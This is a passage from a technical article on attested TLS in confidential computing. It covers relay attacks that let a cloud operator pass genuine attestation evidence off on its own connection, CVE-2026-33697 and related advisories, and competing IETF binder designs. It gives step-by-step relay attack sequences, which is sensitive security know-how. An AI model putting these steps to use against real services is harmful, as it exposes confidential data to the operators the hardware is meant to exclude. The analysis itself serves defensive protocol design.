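In Contrast, firewall rules send all incoming connections to a sidecar proxy, Envoy (Edgeless Systems, *Service mesh*). The host might start the application first, so the guest blocks every incoming connection until the proxy is ready. If the host leaves the sidecar out, the pod should stay unreachable rather than accept unencrypted traffic. The sidecar needs a privileged container to set up these rules, so a flaw in the sidecar could give an attacker control over much of the guest. A developer can also exempt individual ports from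 TLS, which is useful for an application with its own TLS server, but exempting the wrong port would expose the contract.

The contract is readable on the pod's internal network after the sidecar decrypts it. A logging container could copy it there if it has permission to capture network traffic. Even without that permission, the logging container could open port 8001 before the inference program does. The sidecar would then send it the contract, and the TLS connection would look normal to the client. To prevent this, the developer can have the sidecar and the inference program communicate through a socket file that only their two containers mount.

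A TLS server inside the inference program avoids both problems, because only encrypted data crosses the internal network. The client's connection also ends in the intended program. However, every application needs its own correctly configured TLS code, and the private key shares memory with a large, complicated program. For a confidential contract, this design is the better choice if the inference software has a well-maintained TLS library. A measured sidecar is a reasonable alternative in a pod that otherwise runs only the model. With either design, a container that can request evidence for its own key can still impersonate the service, so the developer must restrict the evidence interface or make the evidence identify the caller.

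## Can genuine evidence be passed off on another connection?

Even if the developer of the contract service restricts the evidence interface to the pod's TLS server, the cluster's operator can connect to that server, as any client can, and request evidence to show to somebody else. In a *relay attack*, someone presents genuine evidence from one endpoint on a connection that another endpoint controls. The difficulty depends on the binder. The operator needs only its place on the network path if the report data contains just a nonce, but must first get the server's private key if the report data also contains the matching public key.

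### A nonce alone

If the pod puts the client's nonce in the report data and nothing else, the operator can read the contract as follows:

1. The agent sends ClientHello with a new nonce. The operator intercepts the message.
2. The operator opens its own TLS connection to the pod and sends the agent's nonce as if it were its own.
3. The pod obtains evidence that contains this nonce and returns it. The operator can decrypt the reply because it is one end of this connection.
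4. The operator puts the evidence in a certificate for its own key, sends the certificate to the agent and signs the agent's handshake with that key.
5. The agent finds a valid hardware signature, the right measurements and the nonce it chose. It sends the contract to the operator.

None of these steps requires a stolen key or a flaw in the processor. The nonce shows only that a genuine guest answered after the agent asked, not who delivered the answer. The operator can also forward the contract to the pod and return the real summary, so the agent sees nothing unusual. Goldman and colleagues described much the same attack on TPMs in 2006.

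The agent gets some protection if it also requires an ordinary web certificate for inference.example from a public authority, because the operator then needs such a certificate and its private key. But an operator that runs the service's load balancer may well have both.

### A nonce and the public key

Cocos AI's binder also included the server's public key. The operator can still obtain such evidence by sending the agent's nonce to the pod, but can't pass the agent's other checks without the pod's private key.

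An operator that has stolen this key can send the agent the pod's certificate and its own key share, then sign the handshake with the stolen key, and all five of the client's checks will pass. In TLS 1.3 the stolen key only produces the signature. The operator decrypts the agent's data with the traffic keys that it negotiated itself, so it has to be on the network path during the connection. In their diagram of this attack, Miladinovic and colleagues show the attacker decrypting the data with the stolen key, which does not happen in TLS 1.3.

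How long a thief has to steal the key depends on the design. Cocos AI uses a new key for each connection, so the operator has to extract it while the agent waits for the handshake to finish. If an RA-TLS server generates its key at start-up, a thief has until the next restart.

### Seven binders

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet used ProVerif to test seven binders against relay attacks. ESORICS 2026, a European security conference, accepted their paper. An IETF draft of 5 September 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues' *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, gives the results. The study covers designs in which the server obtains evidence during the TLS handshake. The seven binders use four values, alone or in combination:

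- the client's *TLS nonce*, which is part of every ClientHello
- the client's *attestation nonce*, a separate challenge meant only for the evidence
- the server's public key
- the *early exporter*, a value that the two ends can compute from ClientHello before the server has answered.

The researchers asked whether each binder ties the evidence to each of three secrets of the connection: the Diffie–Hellman secret *gˣʸ*; the client's handshake traffic key, which depends on *gˣʸ* and both hello messages; and the client's application traffic key, which encrypts the contract on its way to the server and depends on every message up to the server's Finished. A binder fails to tie the evidence to a secret if a client can accept the evidence on a connection whose secret is not the one the attested server has. They proved that any binder that ties the evidence to the application key also ties it to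 the handshake key, and that any binder that ties it to the handshake key also ties it to *gˣʸ*.

| Report data contains | Used in | Tied to *gˣʸ* | Tied to handshake key | Tied to application key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing (disputed below) | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce | None found | No | No | No |
| Public key | None found | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | No | No | No |
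| Early exporter | None found | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None found | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | A 2024 IETF draft by Tschofenig, Sheffer and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' proposed binder | Proposal only | Yes | Yes | No |

The same "No" can cover attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. The operator needs no stolen key if the evidence is bound only by a nonce, but if the report data contains the public key, the property fails only when the attacker has the private key. Sardar (2026) states in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that any binder with the server's public key rests on the assumption that the private key doesn't leak.

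On 1 March 2026, Sardar told the IETF's TLS mailing list that every binder failed even the test for *gˣʸ*. In the September draft, the three binders that include the early exporter pass that test, and this later result should replace the older one.

These three probably do better because of how TLS derives its keys. The operator can copy a nonce from the agent's ClientHello into its own, but the early exporter depends on the whole message, including the agent's key share. To get evidence with the right exporter value, the operator would have to forward the agent's ClientHello unchanged. The pod would then encrypt its certificate and evidence with a key derived from the agent's key share, so the operator couldn't read them. However, the early exporter doesn't depend on ServerHello, so it can't tie the evidence to a key that depends on ServerHello.

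The model is limited to handshakes that use Diffie–Hellman key exchange and authenticate only the server. It leaves out handshakes that start from a secret the two ends already share. The researchers began with a version of the protocol they had already repaired against diversion attacks, which steer a client to a different genuine machine, so the failures in the table come only from relays. According to the draft, the security flaws vendors have since published don't depend on weak hash functions or weak Diffie–Hellman groups either.

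### The proposed fix

A binder that includes a connection secret would stop the operator even if the operator had the pod's private key. *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) compares five changes to the handshake. The first four are a modified CertificateVerify message, a second CertificateVerify message, a new signature algorithm and a new message for the evidence. These fix a separate problem with server authentication, but none ties the evidence to a connection secret.

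The fifth change combines a modified CertificateVerify with a new exporter. The server and the client both compute a binder from the handshake secret, which they derive from *gˣʸ*:

```
s1     = Derive-Secret(handshake_secret, "h exp master",
                       ClientHello...ServerHello)
s2     = Derive-Secret(s1, "ra binder", "")
binder = HKDF-Expand-Label(s2, "exporter",
                           Hash(attestation nonce), length)
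```

This binder has the same form as the ordinary TLS exporter, but both ends can compute it as soon as the server has sent ServerHello. The signed evidence contains the binder and a hash of the key that the guest generated. CertificateVerify contains two signatures, one made with the guest's key and one with the machine's long-term key, which an authority has certified.

An operator that relays evidence has a different handshake secret on each of its two connections. The pod's evidence contains the binder for the operator's connection to the pod, while the agent computes the binder for its own connection to the operator. The two binders don't match, even if the operator has a stolen identity key.

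Even this binder can't tie the evidence to the application traffic key, because that key depends on the certificate message, which contains the evidence. The server would need each one to produce the other. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) describes the same obstacle in terms of timing, since the server has to send its evidence before the key exists. Sardar and his co-authors conclude that a server should produce its evidence after the handshake, as it does in newer protocols.

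### CVE-2026-33697

The researchers reported the flaw privately to a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it on 14 December. They informed the IETF in January 2026. Cocos AI's developers described the attack publicly on 27 February and issued a security advisory on 23 March. On 26 March the flaw was added to the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697.

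The entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel processors. Cocos AI redesigned its attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the weakness remained. An attacker must first extract the connection's private key from the guest. NVD lists three ways to do this: physical access to the server, transient execution attacks (which exploit instructions the processor runs ahead of time) and side channels.

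No patch existed when the entry appeared. NVD recommended current firmware and microcode, strict policies for checking evidence, and certificates from an authority for both client and server. These measures make the theft harder but don't remove the flaw. Miladinovic and colleagues had meanwhile planned to adopt the researchers' binder and to consider evidence after the handshake as a longer-term option. Version 0.9.0 then replaced the old flow.

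Severity scores use CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. The advisory has a score of 7.8 and the CVE entry 7.5, both of which count as high. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows how the 7.5 comes about:

- The attacker needs local access to the machine and some privileges on it.
- The attack is complex, but the victim doesn't have to do anything.
- A successful attack does serious damage to confidentiality and integrity, and it affects systems beyond the flawed component.

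In their draft, Sardar and colleagues compare this score with those of other flaws. Heartbleed also has 7.5, while the scored hardware flaws range from 2.5 to 5.9. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores give this conclusion little support, because attackers could exploit Heartbleed from anywhere on the internet, while the relay works only after the attacker has stolen a key. An attacker might need one of the lower-scored hardware flaws to steal that key, and the relay flaw then makes the theft more damaging.

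### Later advisories

Other vendors and projects responded over the summer. The maintainers of a prototype at the Confidential Computing Consortium declared it vulnerable on 17 July and archived it five days later. The latest version of the IETF draft in the table was withdrawn on 23 July. Privasys, which maintains modified versions of the Go language and of rustls, a TLS library, acknowledged in July that CVE-2026-33697 applied to both. On 4 September it archived the affected code and moved to providing evidence after the handshake.

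The advisories published between July and September describe several different faults:

| Product | Date in 2026 | Score | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast before 1.16.0 | 29 July | 7.4 | Accepts valid evidence from any machine |
| Cocos AI on Intel TDX | 16 August | 9.1 | Allows "session-misbinding" |
| Cocos AI on AMD SEV-SNP | 16 August | 9.1 | Can accept evidence with empty or missing report data |
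| Five Privasys packages | 3 September | 7.4 | Do not tie evidence to the TLS session |

An attacker can exploit the flaw in Contrast without the TLS identity key of the pod under attack. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), the attacker must intercept the connection and be able to forge reports or extract secrets from a single TEE machine. Any machine the attacker physically controls is enough, because Contrast checked the software and firmware versions but not which machine had produced the evidence. An attacker who can forge reports can put any value in the report data, including a binder made from the connection's own secrets. The researchers' fix therefore wouldn't help, and the client would have to reject evidence from machines it has no reason to trust.

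The two August advisories for Cocos AI have the higher scores, and judging by their titles, the faults are in the code that checks evidence. Evidence with empty report data is not tied to any key or nonce. A client that accepts it has not checked that the evidence matches the certificate, so an operator can present it with a certificate for its own key, without stealing the pod's key. The operator still needs to get such evidence from a genuine guest with the right measurements. With session misbinding, a client accepts evidence from one session in another, so an operator that can obtain genuine evidence in its own session may not need the pod's key either.

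These two faults are more urgent than CVE-2026-33697 for anyone who runs the affected code, but they are weaker arguments against the design. Sardar and colleagues count both against sending evidence in the handshake, yet a developer could forget to compare the report data in any form of attested TLS, including one that sends the evidence later.

A few days after the first September draft, a revision by Sardar and colleagues added a second Contrast advisory, from 24 August, with a critical score between 9.0 and 10.0. It also added two more for Privasys, scored 7.4 and 6.3. The revision counts 14 published entries, which makes the problem look more varied than it is. Three of them record the original Cocos AI flaw: the advisory, the CVE entry, and a European Union entry with the same title. The first five Privasys entries have almost identical titles and the same finders.

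The Privasys flaws entered the CVE catalogue in October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) covers Privasys's operating system for virtual machines, in versions before tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) covers Privasys's client library before version 0.5.0. OffSeq rates both flaws as critical, while Privasys's own advisories rate them 7.4, which is one level lower.

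It is less clear whether Contrast is still vulnerable. The CVE entry implies that version 1.16.0 fixes the flaw it describes, but in their September revision, Sardar and colleagues listed Contrast and Meta's system as the two implementations that remained vulnerable. Both could be correct, because a client that checks which machine produced the evidence may still use a binder that contains no secret from the connection.

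### What does Meta put in the report data?

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp inside TEEs. In March, Sardar listed the client's TLS nonce as its only binder. If that were right, an operator could relay Meta's evidence without stealing a key, and the flaw would be much more serious than the one in Cocos AI.

An earlier security review suggests otherwise. Trail of Bits, a security firm, examined the system in 2025 and found that the evidence contained nothing from the client, so someone who stole a TLS key could keep using it with the old evidence indefinitely. In response, Meta added the client's TLS nonce to the evidence. The finding makes sense only if the evidence was already tied to the server's key, because otherwise an attacker would not need to steal the key. With the fix, the evidence would depend on both the nonce and the key.

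The researchers have since changed their classification in this direction. The draft of 5 September still lists Meta under the TLS nonce, citing Meta's white paper. The revision a few days later lists it under the attestation nonce and the public key, citing an updated specification. On that reading, Meta's system has the same weakness as Cocos AI's, and an attacker would need the private key to exploit it. Meta doesn't appear to have answered the researchers publicly.

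Sardar also objected in March that a TLS nonce, unlike a separate attestation nonce, doesn't make the evidence fresh. That is hard to reconcile with his group's 2024 analysis of RA-TLS, in which freshness held once the evidence included the client's TLS nonce.

The Trail of Bits reviewers identified the danger of a stolen TLS key, and their review led to a change that limits it. But they missed that a thief on the network path can obtain new evidence for each nonce. The researchers have emphasized that the review didn't find the relay attack, and Sardar presents this as an argument for formal methods, which the reviewers hadn't used.

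### How much comes from outsiders?

Most of the record comes from the people who found the flaw. They wrote the paper and the draft, and vendors credit them in nearly all the advisories. The strongest confirmation is from Cocos AI's developers, who had good reason to dispute the attack but published a description of it and accepted that their binder failed all three tests. The paper also passed peer review at ESORICS.

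Several other endorsements in the draft are weaker than they look. The draft cites Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as having confirmed the results, but the quoted statement is about digital sovereignty and dependence on services such as key management, and doesn't mention relays. The European Union's entry has the same title and score as the CVE entry, and NVD had added no score of its own.

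Sardar and colleagues also report that IETF participants have reproduced the findings. Some did so by changing one value in the researchers' ProVerif model. This confirms the model's result but doesn't test whether the model matches real software. According to the draft, others built their own models and working demonstrations. The researchers have not released attack code and took no data from any live system.

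Steve Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells a different design, so he isn't a neutral judge either. He reads the research as showing a flaw in one way of building a protocol, not in the hardware or remote attestation. That fits the published results. But he doesn't mention the stolen key when he describes the attack, so a reader could conclude that any operator on the network path can impersonate a pod whose evidence contains its public key.

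His alternative is to verify each TEE first, release a shared secret only to those that pass, and use that secret to authenticate connections. An impostor without the secret can't take part. But the secret is in the TEE's memory, as a TLS identity key would be, and a thief who could extract one could probably extract the other.

### Is a leaked key a fair assumption?

Critics and defenders agree on what happens after a leak. They disagree about whether a design should be judged by it.

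Sardar argues that attestation should give the client something that TLS alone doesn't. If the server's private key leaks, ordinary TLS fails, and so does every design he examined. He concludes that attestation adds little security in these products and gives users a false sense of safety.

Miladinovic and colleagues reply that TEEs exist to prevent this leak. They argue that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the guest, and that breaking the isolation of current, well-configured hardware is hard. They also concede that a careful design shouldn't depend entirely on one assumption, and that researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs before. One of their examples is SEVered, an attack on AMD's SEV technology by someone who controls the host.

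Sardar's conclusion is too broad. As long as the key hasn't leaked, evidence that contains its hash shows the client which software holds the key, something an ordinary certificate can't do. His narrower point is correct, because this evidence gives no further protection once the key has leaked.

It therefore matters how often keys leak. In the contract example, the operator owns the machines, so it can mount attacks that need physical access. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one from September, in which an attacker who controls the server puts a device called an interposer on its DDR5 memory and feeds old encrypted data back to the processor. Unmitigated Risk, a blog whose author supports confidential computing, describes a record of vulnerabilities that grows every year.

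An attacker may also get the key without reading the guest's memory. In September, Sardar and colleagues widened their definition of a leak to include keys that an attacker can predict. A virtual machine restored from an old copy, for instance, may repeat random numbers it produced before. They also point to CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could cause some forms of a random-number instruction to return poor values and still report success. Developers can configure the OpenSSL library to use that instruction. Nobody has shown that the flaw produced a weak key in an attested TLS product, but the hardware would sign evidence for a weak key just as it would for a strong one.

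The value of a stronger binder depends on what else the attacker can reach. If the operator can read the guest's memory whenever it likes, it can read the contract there after the pod decrypts it, and no binder makes any difference. A binder made from the connection's secrets helps when the attacker has the identity key but can't see into the guest during the agent's connection. This could happen in several ways:

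- The attacker had brief access to the memory, copied a long-lived key and uses it weeks later.
- The guest generated a predictable key.
- The developer or a key broker had a copy of the key, and it leaked from there.

In each case the operator could impersonate a pod that uses only a nonce and a public key, but not one that uses a binder made from the handshake secret. The binder helps less if the server generates a good new key for every connection, as Cocos AI did. To steal that key in time, the operator must read the guest's memory during the handshake, and it could probably take the traffic keys from the same memory.

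## How can evidence be tied to one TLS connection?

An operator can relay evidence from one connection to another if the same report data is correct for both. To prevent this, the pod can include a value in the report data that is different for every connection and that the client can compute itself. TLS produces several such values at different times, so the choice depends on when the pod requests evidence from the hardware.

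### Before, during or after the handshake

Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, sorts the designs by the moment at which the hardware signs.

| When the hardware signs | What the pod knows about the connection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Nothing | RA-TLS |
| During the handshake | At most both hello messages and the shared secret *gˣʸ* | Contrast, Cocos AI up to 0.8.2 |
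| After the handshake | Everything, including the exporter value | SCONE, Google's Split-Trust Encryption Tool |

Making evidence before the connection requires no change to TLS or to applications, and a server may be able to reuse the evidence, according to Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-chairs SEAT, the IETF working group on attestation and TLS, but was writing as an individual. He thinks a short validity period is good enough for some deployments. It isn't enough in the contract example, because the guest's clock may be wrong and evidence made before a connection exists can't contain anything specific to it.

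If the evidence is made during the handshake, the client knows what software it has reached as soon as the connection opens. Markus Rudy, who has worked on this for Contrast, reports "massive drawbacks" to verifying the evidence during the handshake as well. Verification usually involves calls to other servers and can take far longer than a normal handshake, which can trigger timeouts. A TLS alert is also too short to explain why verification failed. Moving the check into the application would avoid these problems, but the application would then have to interpret the handshake.

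Generating evidence after the handshake requires no changes to TLS. Ayoub Benaissa, another participant in the discussion, says his team built a working version in weeks. But some software above TLS has to run the exchange and hold back the application's data until the exchange succeeds. Rosomakho suggests putting this software in a separate layer between TLS and the application, so that each application doesn't have to implement it.

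The working group has a main proposal for each of the two later moments. Yaron Sheffer, Ionuț Mihalcea, Thomas Fossati and Tirumaleswar Reddy co-wrote both.

### Early attestation

Sheffer and colleagues call their design early attestation, because the evidence arrives inside the handshake. In the version of August 2026, a handshake between the agent and the pod goes as follows:

1. The agent adds an extension to ClientHello. It lists the kinds of evidence the agent can have checked and the verifiers whose results it accepts.
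2. After ServerHello, the pod announces its choice from the list. If the two have nothing in common, the pod ends the handshake with an alert.
3. The pod computes a binder, obtains evidence that contains it and sends the evidence in the Certificate message.
4. The pod signs the handshake in CertificateVerify, as in ordinary TLS.
5. The agent computes the binder for itself and compares it with the one in the evidence. It also has the evidence appraised. If either check fails, it sends an `attestation_failed` alert and closes the connection.

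The pod sends the evidence alongside its certificate, whereas RA-TLS puts the evidence inside the certificate. The pod can therefore use an ordinary certificate for inference.example from a public certificate authority. The draft recommends that applications check both the certificate and the evidence.

A server that doesn't support the extension ignores it and completes a normal handshake. An agent that requires evidence must then close the connection, or the operator could avoid attestation by running old software.

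The pod calculates the binder in two steps:

```
attest_base = HKDF-Expand-Label(0, "attestation base",
                  Hash(ClientHello...ServerHello), Hash.length)

binder      = HKDF-Expand-Label(attest_base, "attestation",
                  Hash(server's public key), Hash.length)
```

TLS normally uses a secret as the first input to `HKDF-Expand-Label`, but here the first input is a string of zeros. The binder is therefore computed only from public data, and anyone who has the server's public key and the two hello messages, which cross the network unencrypted, can compute it.

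Each end puts a new nonce and a new key share in its hello message, so neither end can choose the hash alone, and an honest end never produces the same hello message twice. This property is called *two-sided uniqueness* in the draft.

### Exported authenticators

The other proposal, by Sardar and colleagues, builds on exported authenticators, an existing IETF standard that lets one end of an open TLS connection ask the other to authenticate itself again. In the version of July 2026, the steps are these:

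1. The agent and the pod complete an ordinary TLS handshake, and the agent checks the certificate for inference.example.
2. The agent sends an authenticator request. It contains a context value, which includes the verifier's nonce, and an empty extension that asks for evidence.
3. The pod computes an exporter value from the connection and the context, makes a binder from it and obtains evidence.
4. The pod replies with three messages that have the same names as those in the handshake: Certificate, which now carries the evidence, then CertificateVerify and Finished.
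5. The agent's TLS library checks the three messages. The agent then compares the binder with its own and has the evidence appraised.
6. If everything passes, the agent sends the contract.

The binder has this form:

```
exported_value = TLS-Exporter("Attestation",
                              certificate_request_context, 32)

binder         = Hash(public_key || exported_value)
```

The public key is the one in the authenticator's certificate, and the evidence must also contain a separate hash of it. The exporter value depends on the whole handshake, not only on the hello messages.

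The July text mistakenly gives two different exporter labels, "Attestation" in one section and "Attestation Binding" in another. If the pod's developer followed one section and the agent's developer followed the other, the agent would fail safely, but it would reject every genuine pod and never connect.

The exported-authenticator standard doesn't define how to send the request and the reply. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a way to do this. The server first announces which kinds of attestation it supports, and the client picks one. They then exchange numbered requests and replies, either directly over TLS before the application starts or on a separate stream within an HTTP connection. With HTTP, other streams share the connection, so the client's software must hold them back until the evidence passes verification.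 A client that finds a binder mismatch sends the error `attestation_validation_failed` and closes the connection.

### Resumed sessions

Session resumption is dangerous when attestation happens above TLS. A TLS library resumes sessions without calling the code that checks evidence. It can also send *0-RTT data* with the ClientHello of a resumed session, before the server has answered. The agent could therefore send the contract on a connection for which it has seen no evidence.

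The exported-authenticator draft therefore bans session resumption and 0-RTT data on connections that require attestation. The server must not send session tickets, which a client needs to resume a session. The client must not offer 0-RTT data and must discard any ticket it receives. Every new connection then needs a full handshake and new evidence.

The August version of early attestation has no such rule, though the first version required an endpoint to reject resumption when local policy called for new evidence. A resumed handshake has no Certificate message to carry the evidence, so with this design too, an agent that wants evidence on every connection should refuse to resume sessions.

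### A relay attempt with a stolen key

Suppose the operator has stolen the pod's TLS identity key, which the pod also uses for exported authenticators. All the TLS software runs inside the guest. The operator intercepts the agent's ClientHello, opens its own connection to the pod, and copies as much as it can from one connection to the other. This attack works against a binder made only from a nonce and the public key.

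| Value | Agent's connection to the operator | Operator's connection to the pod | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS nonces | The agent's and the pod's | The agent's and the pod's | Yes |
| Context for the authenticator | Chosen by the agent | Copied by the operator | Yes |
| Public key in the certificate | The pod's | The pod's | Yes |
| Client's key share | *gˣ*, from the agent | *gᵃ*, from the operator | No |
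| Server's key share | *gᵇ*, from the operator | *gʸ*, from the pod | No |
| Shared secret | *gˣᵇ* | *gᵃʸ* | No |
| Hash(ClientHello...ServerHello) | Depends on *gˣ* and *gᵇ* | Depends on *gᵃ* and *gʸ* | No |
| Exporter value | Depends on *gˣᵇ* | Depends on *gᵃʸ* | No |

With early attestation, the pod puts the binder for the operator's connection in its evidence. The operator copies this evidence into its reply to the agent and signs the handshake with the stolen key. The signature is valid, but the agent computes the binder from the hello messages it sent and received. These contain different key shares, so the result doesn't match the binder in the evidence. The agent closes the connection during the handshake and never sends the contract.

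The operator could make the hello messages match by forwarding them unchanged in both directions. The binders would then agree, but the operator would know neither *x* nor *y*, so it could not decrypt the traffic it relayed between the agent and the pod.

The attempt gets further with exported authenticators, because the stolen key is enough to complete the handshake. The agent now has an open connection to the operator and an apparently correct certificate. It sends its authenticator request. The operator sends the same request to the pod, takes the evidence from the pod's reply and builds a new reply around it, signed with the stolen key. The agent's TLS library accepts the signature. The agent then computes the exporter value of its own connection, finds that the binder doesn't match, and closes the connection.

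In this case the contract is safe only if the agent waited for attestation to finish before sending it. The draft requires both ends to wait before they send application data, but TLS doesn't enforce this, and a client that failed to hold its data back correctly would already have sent the contract to the operator.

Both designs depend on key shares, which each end creates anew for every connection, so a thief with the long-lived key doesn't have them. Rudy made this point at a March 2026 meeting, recorded in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, where he offered Diffie–Hellman as a counterexample to the view that no security remains once private keys leak.

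Neither design stops the relay if the pod presents a cached attestation result instead of evidence. A result that the verifier issued yesterday can't contain a value from today's connection. It can include the pod's public key, but the operator in this example can sign with the matching private key. An agent that needs to guard against stolen keys should therefore request evidence.

### A TLS stack outside the guest

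Now suppose the TLS software runs on the host, as in the split arrangement, and the guest puts the host's binder in the report data. The operator doesn't need to steal anything:

1. The agent connects. The host's TLS software answers with its own key share, so it knows the shared secret.
2. The host computes the binder for this connection. It has the hello messages for early attestation, and it can derive the exporter value for an exported authenticator.
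3. The host asks the guest for evidence with this binder and for a signature from the identity key.
4. The agent finds that the signature, the measurements and the binder are all correct. It sends the contract, and the host decrypts it.

The exporter value is no more protection here than the public hash, because the host is one end of the connection.

Sheffer and colleagues recognise that a compromised host could use the TEE as a "signing oracle". They require the TEE to check the binder against the key it holds, but that doesn't prevent the attack here, because the host uses that same key with the guest's help. The other draft is stricter for confidential computing and lists TLS inside the confidential environment among the guarantees that the platform must provide.

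An open evidence interface in the pod has a similar effect when the identity key has leaked. Someone who has the stolen key can run a TLS server outside the guest, compute the right binder for the agent's connection and ask the interface to sign it. Tying evidence to a connection helps only if the TLS server that took part in the handshake is the only program that can request the evidence.

### Does the binder need a secret?

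Sheffer and colleagues argue that a hash of the hello messages protects against relays as well as the exporter value does. A relay succeeds only if evidence from one connection is valid on another, and both values are unique to a connection. They chose the hash because the ordinary exporter value doesn't exist until the handshake is over. An eavesdropper can compute the hash, but can't use it without the private keys for the key shares.

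In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues replied that this binder doesn't prevent relays because it contains no shared secret. They report a ProVerif proof and a pen-and-paper proof in the computational model, which treats attackers as algorithms with limited computing power and some chance of success. They wrote the pen-and-paper proof for an earlier version and state that it also applies to the August one. The property they name is the tie to the application traffic key, the strongest of their three.

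*Separate but Together*, a 2025 paper by Weinhold and colleagues, supports the reply. Its protocol, TLS+RA, also sends evidence during the handshake and uses a *linking hash* as the binder. This hash covers the Diffie–Hellman secret and the hello messages, which include an attestation nonce. According to the paper, without the secret the hash would cover only public information, which would make a relay possible. Sardar co-wrote the paper, as did Sheffer, Mihalcea, Fossati and Yogesh Deshpande, who are four of the early-attestation draft's five authors.

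TLS+RA is designed for what the paper calls independent failure. The identity key signs the handshake, which ties the connection to the domain's owner, and the hardware signs the linking hash, which ties it to the software. If a thief has the identity key, the evidence still shows which software the client has reached. If an attacker can forge evidence but hasn't broken into the guest, the certificate still shows that the domain's owner controls the server. The design assumes that an attacker won't compromise both keys, and it requires the TLS software to run inside the TEE.

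The case for including a secret in the linking hash is weaker than it first appears, because an operator that terminates the agent's TLS connection knows that connection's secret and could compute the hash as easily as one made from public values. Both designs stop such an operator because the pod signs binders only for handshakes it took part in.

The researchers' own results also count against a general rule. In their model, binders that include the early exporter pass the test for *gˣʸ*. The researchers modelled a handshake without a secret agreed beforehand, and Sheffer and colleagues point out that the early exporter has no secret input in this kind of handshake. It depends only on ClientHello, so a binder made from public data passed. The new binder also covers ClientHello and ServerHello.

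Finally, the researchers' own proposed binder also fails the strongest test, as must any binder in evidence sent during the handshake, so failing it doesn't favor either side. If only the agent and the pod know *gˣʸ*, nobody else can compute the application key, whether or not the binder is tied to that key. The reply doesn't include the new binder's results on the two weaker tests, which would be more informative.

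Including the shared secret in the binder adds some margin. If an attacker could find two different pairs of hello messages with the same hash, a public binder would be identical for both, but one that also depended on the secret would still differ. The early-attestation argument therefore depends on a collision-resistant hash function, new key shares for every connection and TLS software inside the guest. Exported authenticators also require TLS inside the guest, as well as a client that waits for the evidence and never resumes a session.

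The formal analysis of both drafts is incomplete. Sheffer and colleagues write that their draft's security properties still need formal validation, and the only reported proofs about their binder come from its critics. The July draft describes the analysis for exported authenticators as work in progress, and Sardar and colleagues say they believe such a design can pass the strongest test. At the March meeting, Sardar thanked Nathanael Ritz, who has proposed a third protocol, for independently verifying the draft. Jonathan Hoyland reported from his earlier analysis of exported authenticators that two authenticators on one connection don't prove that the same device made both. This gap matters to a client that repeats the attestation.

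Based on the published arguments, either binder should prevent the relay attack that uses a stolen key when TLS runs inside the guest. The exporter value is the safer choice because it covers the whole handshake and depends on the handshake's secret.

### The cost in time

Supporters of early attestation want to avoid an extra exchange of messages after the handshake. Two sets of measurements show when that matters.

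Weinhold and colleagues built TLS+RA on OpenSSL. They had to add one function because OpenSSL's normal exporter works only after the handshake. They ran each test 100 times on an Amazon virtual machine with SEV-SNP, a desktop computer with a firmware TPM, and a Raspberry Pi with a separate TPM chip. Generating a report took 6 ms with SEV-SNP and 210 ms with the separate chip. With a simulated network delay of 80 ms in each direction, roughly the delay between continents, attestation made the SEV-SNP handshake take 5 percent longer.

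A version built for comparison performs attestation after the handshake and needs twice as many round trips. With SEV-SNP and a delay of 10 ms or more, it took over twice as long as plain TLS. Some older designs also encrypt everything a second time inside the TLS connection, which reduced throughput. TLS+RA had about the same throughput as plain TLS, and exported authenticators also avoid a second layer of encryption.

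Rudy measured Contrast in a testing lab and shared the preliminary results with the working group in January 2026. His client ran on the same machine as the server, so network delay was close to zero.

| Median time in Contrast | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the connection until the client has the evidence | 140 ms | 1,020 ms |
| Verification of the evidence | Not measured | 340 ms |

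His figures include the TLS handshake and everything Contrast does to obtain evidence, so the 140 ms isn't comparable with the 6 ms for an SEV-SNP report alone. He wasn't sure why TDX was so slow. One possible reason is that an Intel quote includes certificates that the machine must fetch first, while with AMD the client fetches them later. The client spent most of the verification time waiting for other servers, and it could reduce that wait by keeping local copies of what it downloads.

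Rudy concludes that saving a round trip isn't a sensible goal, since making evidence takes much longer than a normal round trip. Rosomakho answers that this depends on the distance. Both are right about their own cases. A round trip between continents takes about 160 ms, which is much less than the second Rudy gives for making evidence on TDX but far more than the 6 ms Weinhold and colleagues measured. Rosomakho adds that a pause just after a connection opens can disrupt a live stream more than a slower handshake does.

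A delay of about a second hardly matters for an agent that sends one long contract and waits for a summary. It will noticeably slow a service that opens many short connections, especially if the service can't resume sessions.

### The working group's limits

The charter, in IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, sets several limits on what the group may standardise:

- The protocol must work with TLS 1.3 and not with older versions.
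- It may define TLS extensions and use exporters, but it may not add, remove or modify handshake messages, or modify the key schedule, the sequence of steps by which TLS derives its keys.
- It must allow new evidence for each connection.
- It must not reduce the privacy or security of ordinary TLS connections.

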